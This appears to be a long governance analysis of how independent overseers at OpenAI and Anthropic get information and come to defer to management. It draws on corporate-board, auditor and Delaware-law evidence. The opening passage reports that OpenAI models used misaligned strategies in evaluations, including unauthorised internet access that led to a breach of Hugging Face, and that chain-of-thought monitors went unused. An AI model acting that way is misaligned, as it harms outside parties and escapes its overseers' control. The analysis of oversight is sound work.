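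People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble for weeks before the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. On 27 June, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by Not For Private Gain. On 5 July the company opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests. The breach followed within about a week. In a letter to OpenAI, US Representative Casar's office complained that the company let evaluations continue after both the June and July warnings. Axios drew the same conclusion from the technical report in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

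Much less is known about the committee. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July, it said the committee would oversee the review and was receiving regular briefings on the new controls. That describes the committee's role after the breach, and Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it did not know whether OpenAI had told the committee about the earlier failures. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to Altman to ask when the committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the company or its board had ever rejected a recommendation from it. The letter requested an answer by 24 September.

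If the committee heard nothing before July, it may be because the company's leaders did not understand the problem themselves. OpenAI has written that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know what the team had seen in May, or why it mattered. The company had also not run its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, on these evaluations. It estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Even an honest briefing from those leaders in early July would have left out the most important facts.

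Another explanation is that some executives received warnings and did not pass them on to the committee. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time. The employees are anonymous, and Marcus is a persistent critic of the company, but the newspaper had seen the messages. The committee may also have known about the warnings and deferred to management's view that testing could go on, in which case more information would not have solved the problem.

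Management's description of the incident changed as well. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the breach "primarily as a security issue", and only later as the work of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Both descriptions are accurate, but a committee that hears about a security issue will probably ask about passwords and software patches, and may not think to ask how the company trains its models.

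What the committee hears also affects the directors' legal duty. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not its investors' returns, when they decide safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain noted in an earlier update that these issues include "all actions and decisions of the members of the Safety and Security Committee". The duty therefore clearly covers anything the committee takes up. Whether it covers a problem that never reaches the committee depends on how OpenAI interprets the rest of the definition, and OpenAI had not publicly explained its interpretation by September 2026.

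California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported the state's allegation that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". The allegation concerns how the company ran its tests and does not necessarily involve the committee. According to TV3's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, a company spokesman replied that OpenAI had acted thoroughly and openly to understand and correct the models' behaviour. He added that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that all the major laboratories face, but he did not say what the committee had known.

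OpenAI's first annual report on its mission could supply the answer. The agreements require the report, which was due soon after the restructuring's first anniversary in late October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked that it describe how the company kept the committee informed as incidents came to light and how the committee responded. Such a report would help, but Ebrahim (2026), who studies nonprofits at Tufts University, points out that the board of a public benefit corporation decides which benefits and harms to report, so readers would again be looking at results the company had picked.

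### Anthropic's trustees and Facebook's Oversight Board

Anthropic's trustees can request information and have also received routine reports under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under the version in force until February 2026, trustees received two documents before the company released a model. The Capability Report assessed what dangerous things the model could do, and the Safeguards Report assessed whether the protections were adequate. Anthropic also consulted the trustees about changes to the policy. The company then rewrote the policy around broader Risk Reports.

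Getting a report before a release is much better than getting it afterwards, and a fixed format makes it harder to leave out an awkward subject entirely. But company staff write all these reports. A trustee who reads one carefully still doesn't know which tests the staff considered but never ran, unless they tell her or she knows enough to ask.

An earlier case from social media shows how little overseers can learn by asking a direct question. Facebook, now Meta, set up an Oversight Board of outside experts to review its decisions about what users may post. In 2021 it asked the board to rule on its suspension of Donald Trump but did not mention "cross-check", a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review before Facebook could remove them. The board learned of cross-check by asking whether Trump's account had gone through the ordinary process. Facebook then told the board that the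 system applied to only "a small number of decisions".

That September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported from leaked documents that the system had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. In its October transparency report, the Oversight Board complained that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming". Facebook conceded that its phrase could mislead, and explained that the number seemed small to teams handling millions of decisions a day. That explanation may well be sincere, and the answer was defensible from inside the company. But although the board had asked a good question, it took a leak to reveal how much Facebook's answer had left out.

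### Observer seats, direct lines to staff and ordered tests

An observer seat like Kolter's lets an overseer hear directors argue before they settle on an official position. It helps most when the overseer would otherwise hear about an issue late or only in management's framing. It would have done little about the warnings of May 2026, which had not reached the leaders who were supposed to act on them. Executives who dislike having an observer in the room can also have their frank conversations elsewhere.

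Overseers who talk directly to staff can learn things that have not been passed up through management. The team that noticed the trouble in May knew something its leaders did not, and the two employees who wrote to executives might also have written to the committee if they had trusted it to listen. OpenAI's committee has regular contact with "representatives" of the safety teams, but the value of that contact depends partly on who picks them. If management does, the committee is again relying on a sample that management selected.

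Employees also choose what to show overseers. In the example of the five tests, suppose an unhappy engineer searches for a failed test to show the overseer. If the engineer had picked a test at random and it had failed, the overseer's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous should rise from 20% to about 56%. Because the engineer searched for a failure, it should rise only to about 37%, since even a safe model fails at least one of five tests about 41% of the time. The OpenAI directors of 2023 faced this problem when they relied on a memo full of secondhand screenshots. An employee's warning is a good reason to investigate, but it is seldom enough to decide the matter.

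A right to order tests does the most to reduce management's control over the evidence. One clean result from a test the overseer chose lowers the danger to about 12%, whereas two clean results that management chose lower it only to about 17%. Kolter's requests for more data come close to such a right. They also discourage executives from withholding information, because if the committee can delay a launch until it is satisfied, executives gain by sending everything at the start. One of the assumptions behind Adams and Ferreira's result then no longer holds.

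To use the right well, an overseer has to know what to ask for, and somebody outside management has to run the test or at least watch it. That is a lot to expect of part-time members without their own staff. A complete list of the models a company is testing, and of every test it has run on them, would make the job easier and would take little effort to keep. With such a list, the overseer in the example would know that four results were missing.

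The power to delay a launch also gives overseers no leverage over a model the company doesn't plan to launch, such as the research model behind the Hugging Face breach. The attorneys general gave OpenAI's committee oversight of how the company develops models as well as how it releases them, so the committee may already be able to demand changes to an internal test. But it would need to hear about the test while it was still running.

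## Who chooses the overseers, and who can remove them?

An overseer who hears about a problem in time still has to be willing to act on it. Her willingness depends partly on who gave her the job, who decides whether she keeps it, and whether anyone can weaken the body she sits on. All of these can influence her even if she owns no shares.

### How the power to appoint leads to deference

Executives who help choose a trustee can influence oversight before she makes any decisions. They can do this without extracting a promise from her, just by preferring candidates who seem reasonable, because most people find those who agree with them reasonable.

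Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the qualified candidates would each vote to block a doubtful release 60% of the time, and the other half 20% of the time. If five trustees were picked at random, a majority would vote to block about 32% of the time. If management picked them and filled each seat from the second group 80% of the time, the average trustee's chance of voting to block would fall from 40% to 28%. The chance of a majority would then fall to about 14%, even though the trustees would vote honestly in both cases.

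Once appointed, a trustee may want another term because she enjoys the work or believes her replacement would be worse. If the people who decide on her renewal dislike conflict, every objection puts her seat at some risk. She may then give way on a release she considers moderately risky so that she will still be there for a very risky one. That can be good judgement, but the same reasoning can also lead her to keep giving way for years.

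The risk that the trust will lose its powers can sway even a trustee who wants nothing for herself and doesn't care about keeping her seat, without anyone threatening her. Suppose she values the good done by blocking one release at 1, and the good the trust could do in the rest of its life at 10. If she thinks there is a 15% chance that the company would respond by abolishing the trust, blocking has an expected loss of 1.5, which is more than the gain of 1, so she approves the release. She would block it only if she put that chance below 10%.

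The weak point in her reasoning is the figure of 10. A trust does good only if its trustees are willing to use their powers. If they expect to reason this way about every future release, they will never block one, so they have very little future good to protect. Waiting makes sense only if she can describe the kind of case in which she would oppose management.

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. According to its 2023 statement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined in January 2026, Anthropic said existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic".

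Nine people have served so far.

| Trustee | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | December 2023, to avoid conflicts with his work at the research institute RAND |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | April 2024, for the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 | January 2026, at the end of her term |
| Zachary Robinson | 2023 | January 2026, at the end of his term |
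| Richard Fontaine | 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026 | August 2026, to become an Anthropic executive |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 | Still serving |

Under these rules, an executive who wanted to get rid of a trustee would have to persuade the other trustees. That protects trustees far better than letting the chief executive hire and fire them. But one year is a very short term, and "consultation" could mean anything from a courtesy call to an effective veto. Trustees who want a close working relationship with the company are unlikely to elect someone its leaders strongly oppose.

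Shah is the only remaining trustee from the group the company originally chose. The company's first selection therefore matters less than it did, but those founding trustees chose the next ones, who helped choose the ones after them. If the founding group leaned towards management, its successors may too.

None of the known reasons for leaving suggests that a trustee lost a seat for objecting to something. Cuéllar's departure raises a different concern, because he left after about seven months to become the company's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that he was hoping for the post while he was a trustee. But later trustees now know that the company may offer one of them a senior job, and an ambitious trustee might want to stay on good terms with the people who make such offers, even apart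 from the salary.

Praise between trustees and executives at an appointment is weak evidence of how a company selects trustees. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* quoted Cuéllar praising the leadership's "genuine commitment" to thinking about the effects of its work, but almost anyone would say something polite on joining. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised Stubbs, an astrophysicist, for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". Stubbs helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which surprised nearly everyone. A company looking for a pliable trustee could have found a safer choice, but his scientific record doesn't show that he would disagree with Anthropic's executives.

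The choice of trustees also determines what expertise the Trust has. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, reviewed its membership in August 2026 and thought it covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but the risk of losing control of AI less well. Christiano had been the Trust's leading specialist on that risk. Stubbs brought more scientific knowledge in October, but Mowshowitz (2026) still called the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share prospectus. Trustees who cannot assess a technical claim have to rely on someone who can, and that person may well work for the company.

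### Who fills the seven board seats

Anthropic's founders effectively control three of its seven board seats, the ones the Trust does not fill, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). They do so through Founder LLC, which holds a single share that carries their majority of the general vote. Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* explains that a majority of the seven co-founders decides how to vote that share, so any four can choose who fills those three seats.

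The Trust's four directors depend on the trustees, not the chief executive, to keep their seats. NDTV Profit describes them as holding a majority of the board's *authorised* seats, but that majority is thin, and a vacancy can leave them without a majority of the sitting directors.

That seems to have happened in 2026. Anthropic announced in April that the Trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. On 22 May one of them, the software executive Jay Kreps, stepped down, which by Kingston's count left three directors elected by the Trust and three by stockholders. Kingston was also unsure who the Trust's fourth appointee had been in April. He first inferred that it was Chris Liddell, a former White House official, but later thought it more likely that the company was counting Daniela Amodei. If that is right, the Trust's first majority included the company's own president, and without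 her it would have had three of the seven directors.

The independent Trust's power over Anthropic's board has allowed an executive to help choose directors. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder controls the election of most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power, and Reuters reported that it was using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on its nominating and corporate governance committee. The Trust still decides who fills its own four seats, so her role matters most for the other seats and for the advice trustees receive about candidates.

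### Who can dissolve the Trust

NPR reported that the founders could also help dissolve the Trust, which would take the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Mowshowitz, in his reading of the prospectus, wrote instead that the founders can overrule the Trust "with the employees".

These accounts probably describe the same rule. If the founders' 50.1% counted towards the shareholder vote, requiring that vote as well as the founders' approval would add nothing. Mowshowitz treats employees as necessary partners, which suggests that the 50.1% doesn't count. Employees other than the founders have their own class of stock, Class E. NDTV Profit says this stock carries votes on limited matters and no economic rights. The future of the Trust may be one of those matters.

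The threat used to come from stockholders. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough supermajority of them could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority grew as the Trust gained seats. Morley and colleagues presented this as a failsafe in case the experimental structure went wrong. In June 2026, Fortune still described investors as able to end the Trust. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter consider that power a merit.

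Under the new terms, outside investors cannot end the Trust unless every founder agrees. This makes the Trust more independent of commercial success, because trustees who annoy Anthropic's investors are safer than before. But the founders include the chief executive and the president, whom the trustees are supposed to check, so the change also makes the Trust less independent of management.

Requiring all seven founders to agree to dissolution is a protection only if at least one of them is willing to break with the other six during a serious dispute, when doing so would be hardest. If each founder had a 70% chance of supporting dissolution and decided separately, all seven would agree only about 8% of the time. If they talked it over and moved together, the figure could be close to 70%. Reuters described them as a close-knit group that had stayed united for five years and left OpenAI together.

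### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

The company's reasons for limiting the Trust are understandable. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, gave a similar explanation in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. "They don't want their company to fall apart," she said, though she thought a crisis like OpenAI's could still happen at Anthropic.

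The prospectus also justifies giving the founders so much power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may be, since they have been warning about the dangers of AI for longer than most of their trustees. But a company that creates a body to check its leaders has accepted that they could be wrong, so their sincerity is a poor reason to let them help abolish that body.

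The best-known criticism of the earlier terms is Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). Anthropic had not published the details of the Trust, and the company's stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. He added that the agreement might leave trustees powerless in practice, even if its drafters had not intended that.

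The share listing partly addressed his concerns. Anthropic has now disclosed how the Trust fills seats and how it can end, and the Trust has some formal power because it elects four of seven directors. His deeper worry remains in a different form, because the founders and their allies are now the people who can end the Trust.

Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a fight over whether to hold back a model for more safety tests, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". NPR reported that each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion and that employees held an estimated $232 billion in equity. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but a fifth of $20 billion is still $4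 billion. Even though the trustees have no financial stake, money can still influence the decision if the people who can dissolve the Trust have so much of it.

Tallarita is describing a possibility, and acting on it would have serious consequences for the founders. They would have to tell customers, regulators and their own safety researchers that they had abolished their safety overseer during a dispute about safety. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the Trust and the founders had helped them delay the release of Anthropic's Mythos model for several months. He added that they believed they were leading the industry at the time. Because both sides wanted that delay, it doesn't show what would happen if only the trustees wanted one.

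The danger should shrink as founders leave, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have gone. Until then, trustees may avoid a fight because they aren't sure they would survive it.

### OpenAI's overlapping boards

Only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, so they choose and supervise themselves.

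The change of directors in 2023 left OpenAI's nonprofit with a board that Altman had agreed to, and that board elected the directors who followed. They include people with long independent careers, and several may be willing to oppose him. But nobody outside the board chose them, and a majority of the board could presumably remove a director, as four of the six members did with Altman.

The attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap. As Not For Private Gain explains, the restructuring agreements gave OpenAI a year, until late October 2026, to have at least one director besides Zico Kolter who sits only on the Foundation's board. Ten months in, OpenAI had not named one. It had added two directors, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY, but the OpenAI Foundation announced that the two would sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain pointed out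 that their companies are prominent OpenAI customers, so both men have commercial ties to OpenAI whether or not they hold its shares.

In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee. According to its announcement, he joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) instead reported that he was joining both boards, which would have left the requirement unmet.

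Christiano's appointment therefore appears to meet the requirement. Kolter is also an observer there, and the attorneys general still treated him as sitting only on the Foundation's board, so it would be strange to treat Christiano differently.

Christiano doesn't look like someone management chose for being agreeable. He once worked at OpenAI, so he isn't a complete outsider. But in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, which is an unusual warning from a new director. He added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized the company's safety practices.

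One critical director can ask better questions and make it harder for a committee to approve something without discussion, but he cannot protect the committee if the rest of the board turns against it. Kolter and Christiano are a small minority on a board whose other members all have duties to the company as well as to the Foundation. To address this, the agreements require those members to attend annual training on their duties to each board. The training may help a director who is unsure which duty applies, but it will do little for one who is reluctant to overrule a decision she has already supported in her other role.

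### The evidence from company boards and factory audits

The best-known statistical evidence on director selection comes from ordinary companies. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) measured co-option as the share of a company's directors who joined after its chief executive took office. The average was about 47% among the large and medium-sized American companies they studied from 1996 to 2010.

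Boards with more co-opted directors, meaning those appointed after the chief executive took office, monitored less. Poor performance raised the chief executive's chance of losing the job by a smaller amount. Chief executives were paid more, but their pay was not more closely tied to results, and their companies invested more. The share of directors who were both independent and appointed *before* the chief executive was a better predictor of monitoring than the usual count of independent directors. Many co-opted directors met every formal test of independence but were less willing to act than independent directors who had been appointed earlier.

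The study doesn't prove that being appointed under a chief executive makes directors lenient. A good chief executive stays longer, so more directors join during his tenure, and the board may leave him alone because he is doing well. Coles and colleagues adjusted for how long he had served, but companies don't choose directors at random, and no adjustment can account for every difference between companies. Outside directors at these companies also commonly hold stock, so the results don't show how people without shares behave. They do suggest that giving directors a stake in the company's success is not enough to stop them from deferring to the chief executive.

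The measure also works badly for AI companies still run by a founder. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since it began, so every outside director counts as co-opted, including those elected by the Trust. A measure based on who chose each director would clearly distinguish Trust appointees from directors chosen by the founders. The original measure is more informative at OpenAI, because every outside director who has joined since the 2023 settlement did so under Altman.

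An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer to testing cause and effect. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's environmental regulator and 473 industrial plants. Each plant normally hired and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. The researchers and the regulator changed this arrangement for two years at about half of the plants, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors for accuracy as well.

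Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was complying. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

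Many of the auditors worked under both systems, and the same firms reported more truthfully under the new one, where a plant couldn't replace its auditor the next year. This makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest people.

But the experiment changed who paid the auditors as well as who chose them, and it added repeat measurements and bonuses for accuracy, so it cannot isolate the effect of appointment. To do that, researchers would have to assign auditors at random while the plants went on paying them, or let the plants choose while a central fund paid. The Gujarat results show that the terms of an appointment can matter enormously, but not how much of the effect would remain for overseers with no financial stake.

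### Outside appointers, single terms and removal for cause

Selection would be addressed most directly by an outside appointer, such as a court, a scientific academy or a public official, who could choose some of the trustees or draw up a list from which the existing trustees had to pick. At OpenAI, the attorneys general required another director who sits only on the Foundation's board, but they let the board choose that person.

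Outside appointers have interests of their own. The government is the most obvious candidate, but Anthropic's negotiations with the US government broke down in February 2026 in a dispute that NPR linked to autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Trustees chosen by that government might have readily overruled management to meet the government's demands. An academy would have less at stake, but it would also know less about the company and might choose eminent people with little time for the role. Giving several appointers one seat each would limit the damage any one of them could do.

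Random assignment, as in Gujarat, suits evaluators better than trustees. A regulator can keep a pool of qualified testing firms and send any of them to any company, but a trustee needs years to learn how one company works.

Trustees who served a single long term, such as six years, wouldn't need the goodwill of their colleagues or the company to keep their seats, and they would have time to learn the job. But a lazy or captured trustee would also stay for the full six years. A long term also wouldn't have kept Cuéllar from leaving for a job at the company. To prevent such moves, Anthropic would have to make trustees wait some years before working for it, which would occasionally keep it from hiring someone good.

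Removal only for cause means an overseer can lose her seat for misconduct or neglect but not for an unwelcome decision. This protection works only if someone other than the people she oversees decides what counts as neglect. Executives who want to remove her can always say she misunderstood the technology or damaged trust, and they may believe it.

The Comptroller General, who heads the US government's main audit office, has all three protections. Leaders in Congress recommend candidates to the president, who nominates one for a single 15-year term. Only Congress can remove the Comptroller General, by impeachment or for reasons listed in law. The office audits the president's administration, so it would be much weaker if a president could replace its head after a critical report.

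At Anthropic, these rules would protect the trustees from losing their seats one by one, but the founders and their allies could still dissolve the whole Trust. Reducing that threat would take a rule about dissolution, such as one that delays the effect of any vote to end the Trust by a year and requires the company to publish the trustees' objections immediately. The founders could still dissolve the Trust if it went badly wrong, but they could no longer use that power to win a dispute over a release due the next month.

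OpenAI's committee already has some protection of this kind, because the company cannot cancel its agreements with two attorneys general on its own, though it can ask them to reopen the terms. Fortune quoted a prediction that OpenAI might do so if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the committee's rights would survive a public listing. Altman delayed the listing in September 2026, so the attorneys general may not receive such a request for some time.

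## How do social ties and a shared mission lead to deference?

An overseer who likes and admires the executives and shares their goals may defer to them without any pressure, and it will probably feel to her like agreement. Rules about appointment and removal don't prevent this, because they protect her only from executives who want to punish her.

### Identity, status and relationships

Kwak thinks regulators absorb an industry's views by three routes, of which identity needs the least contact. People favour members of their own group even when the group means almost nothing. Kwak cites experiments in which researchers sorted strangers into groups on trivial grounds, and participants then gave more money to their own group and punished its members less. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted people from their own platoon more, even though platoon assignment was random.

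AI overseers can have much more reason to see a company's staff as people like themselves. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's safety committee, once worked at OpenAI and has long studied the same risks as its safety researchers. If one of those researchers tells the committee that a worrying test result is harmless, a member with his background might treat this as a colleague's opinion, while a stranger would treat it as the company's. Nothing suggests that Christiano has been lenient with anyone for this reason, and his background should also help him spot a bad explanation.

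Status can work between people who have nothing in common. In one experiment, researchers told participants that a quiz had picked out the "stars" among them. The choice was effectively random, but people still offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak notes that status matters most where people can't easily learn for themselves, and a trustee without technical training is in that position when she listens to the scientists who built a model. Richard Fontaine, for example, came to Anthropic's Trust from a national security think tank. But some trustees have more prestige than the executives. Ben Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve and won a Nobel prize, so the risk in his case may be that other trustees defer to him on subjects far from economics. (Kwak mentions a society in which great turtle hunters get a better hearing on public affairs.)

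Relationships matter because people care what others think of them, especially those they will meet again. Supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the speed of the colleagues directly behind them, unless their shifts rarely overlapped. Kwak also quotes the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who met officials at the US Treasury, came away liking them more, and wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little". Kwak attended a similar briefing, which offered no material benefit except cookies.

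When Fontaine joined the Trust, Anthropic published his statement that conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and the Trust's team had made clear that the company took the implications of AI seriously. Talking to people is a sensible way to decide whether to work with them, but it is also how Waldman came to feel sympathy for the Treasury. We can't tell from the statement how much of Fontaine's confidence came from evidence and how much came from liking the people he met.

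Kwak expects these influences to be strongest when an industry is prestigious and has a social purpose its regulators can share, when the two sides mix socially, and when the questions are technical. AI fits that description about as well as finance did. Kwak also suggests that an industry will rely on these influences more when it can't use money. A ban on shareholding might therefore make friendship and prestige relatively more important.

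### Friendship on company boards

The best statistical evidence comes from ordinary companies, where directors can pass every financial test of independence and still be the chief executive's friends. *It pays to have friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) studied the boards of Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. It generally counted a director as socially tied to the chief executive if they shared at least two of these five: university, military service, home region, academic discipline and industry. By the usual financial and family tests, 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% were once socially tied directors no longer counted as independent. Boards that passed both tests paid the chief executive about $3.3 million a year less, against an average of $12.8 million, and tied the chief executive's pay and job more closely to results.

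The measure of social ties almost certainly treats some people who have never met as connected. A machine-learning researcher who had worked in industry might count as tied to the heads of several AI companies just because they share a discipline and an industry. Cause and effect are also uncertain, because a chief executive powerful enough to get a very large salary can probably get his friends onto the board.

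Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, tried to get round that problem by looking at what happened when directors died or retired. They studied 2,083 American companies from 2000 to 2007 and counted a director as tied to the chief executive if the two could have met on an outside board, at a former employer, at a school they attended at the same time, or through a club or charity. When an independent director with such a tie left, the company's value relative to its assets rose about 7% more than when a director without one left. Companies with many ties also made more acquisitions. Their bids cost their own shareholders $473 million on average, $354 million more than other companies' bids.

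The 7% estimate is uncertain because most versions of it are only marginally significant. The gain was concentrated in companies whose shareholders had weak rights, which suggests that other checks can make up for a friendly board. But the difference between those companies and the rest was not statistically significant. Lee (2012) found the opposite on acquisitions in *Social Networks, Risk Taking, and Firm Value*. In a large sample of American companies from 2000 to 2010, those with more ties between directors and the chief executive bought fewer businesses.

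Directors had money at stake in all three studies, as they did in the research on co-opted boards. A director with stock loses money on an overpaid chief executive or a wasteful merger, so her shares gave her a reason to object, and friendship seems to have outweighed it. That makes the findings relevant to overseers without shares. At an AI company, shares would more often push a director towards a launch, as would friendship with the executives, and removing the shares would leave the friendship in place. The studies can't separate affection from the wish to keep a well-paid seat, though, so they don't show how strong the effect of friendship would be alone.

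### How Delaware's courts treat friendship

Courts in Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's business are incorporated, have had to decide when a social tie makes a director unfit to judge someone. In *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003), shareholders accused Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief executive, and other directors of trading on inside information. Oracle appointed two Stanford professors to decide whether the company should pursue the claims, and they recommended dropping the case. One of the accused directors also taught at Stanford and had once taught one of the professors. Another was a Stanford alumnus and donor, and Ellison had given money to the university and discussed giving more.

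Both professors had tenure, and their pay did not depend on the men they were investigating. The judge, Leo Strine, still ruled that they had failed to prove their independence, because people act on loyalties and social pressures as well as on money. He did not find that they had acted in bad faith. The gifts to Stanford mean the case does not show the effect of friendship alone, but it is the clearest statement by an American court that financial independence is not always enough.

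A year later, in *Beam v. Stewart*, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a challenge based on friendship. A shareholder in Martha Stewart's media company wanted to sue Stewart on the company's behalf and argued that its directors were too close to her to decide fairly whether to sue. The shareholder's evidence was that they moved in the same circles, that one had attended the same wedding party as Stewart, and that a magazine had described their friendship. The court required facts suggesting that a director would rather risk her reputation than the relationship.

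The burden of proof explains much of the difference. Oracle's special committee had to prove its independence, while Stewart's directors were presumed independent until the shareholder gave specific reasons for doubt. Closer ties can provide such reasons. In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), the same court doubted the independence of a director who co-owned a private aeroplane with her husband and the company's controlling shareholder.

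Delaware changed its corporate law in March 2025, making such doubts harder to establish at listed companies. If the board decides that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, courts must presume that she is disinterested in a deal to which she is not a party, and a shareholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise. Exchange rules cover jobs, payments and relatives in detail but leave friendship largely to the board's judgment. The amendments also limit the documents that shareholders can usually inspect to mainly formal records, such as minutes and directors' independence questionnaires, so emails that would reveal a close friendship are now harder to get. A non-financial relationship can still disqualify a director if a shareholder proves that it is serious enough.

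A stock-exchange listing lets Anthropic's directors benefit from the presumption. The presumption doesn't cover the company's trustees, because they are not directors. It mostly concerns deals in which a director, executive or controlling shareholder has a personal interest, and a decision that a model is safe enough to release would rarely reach a court as that kind of deal. If friendship distorts such a decision, a shareholder lawsuit is unlikely to correct it.

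### Auditors who identify with their clients

Professional rules bar auditors from owning shares in their clients, which makes them similar in one respect to AI company overseers with no financial stake. In *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, Bamber and Iyer (2007) surveyed 252 practising auditors about how far they identified with a client, meaning that they saw its aims and standing as their own. Those who identified more were more likely to accept the client's preferred position, while experienced auditors and those who identified strongly with their profession were less likely to. But clients pay audit firms, so money could also have encouraged deference, and a survey can't show whether identifying with a client leads auditors to agree with it or the reverse. An auditor might identify with a client because it has usually turned out to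 be right.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment that came closer to removing financial incentives. In it, 139 auditors from a large accounting firm judged five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor considering buying in. The company was imaginary, so it could not reward anyone. Auditors who imagined working for it approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others (p = 0.037).

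The difference is less than half a case out of five. But the instruction was very weak, and the auditors had good reason to guard against bias. They had all recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The result suggests that just being told whose side you are on can shift your judgement a little, though these auditors may have learned what the role requires from years of working for paying clients.

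In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues asked 112 people to act as buyers, sellers or their agents in the sale of a fictional company. The agents first valued the company publicly, then gave a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. They could earn an extra $3 if the private figure came within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate. The private valuations still favoured the side the agents had represented, so the agents seem to have believed their own advocacy. Some agents received a fixed $9 whatever the price, but others earned more if their side did well, so the overall result combines agents with and without a financial stake.

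How AI overseers understand their role may affect their judgment in the same way. Anthropic describes its Trust as "designed to help Anthropic achieve its public benefit mission". A trustee who sees her job as helping the company might interpret an ambiguous test result more favorably than one who sees it as checking the company, even if both have the same powers.

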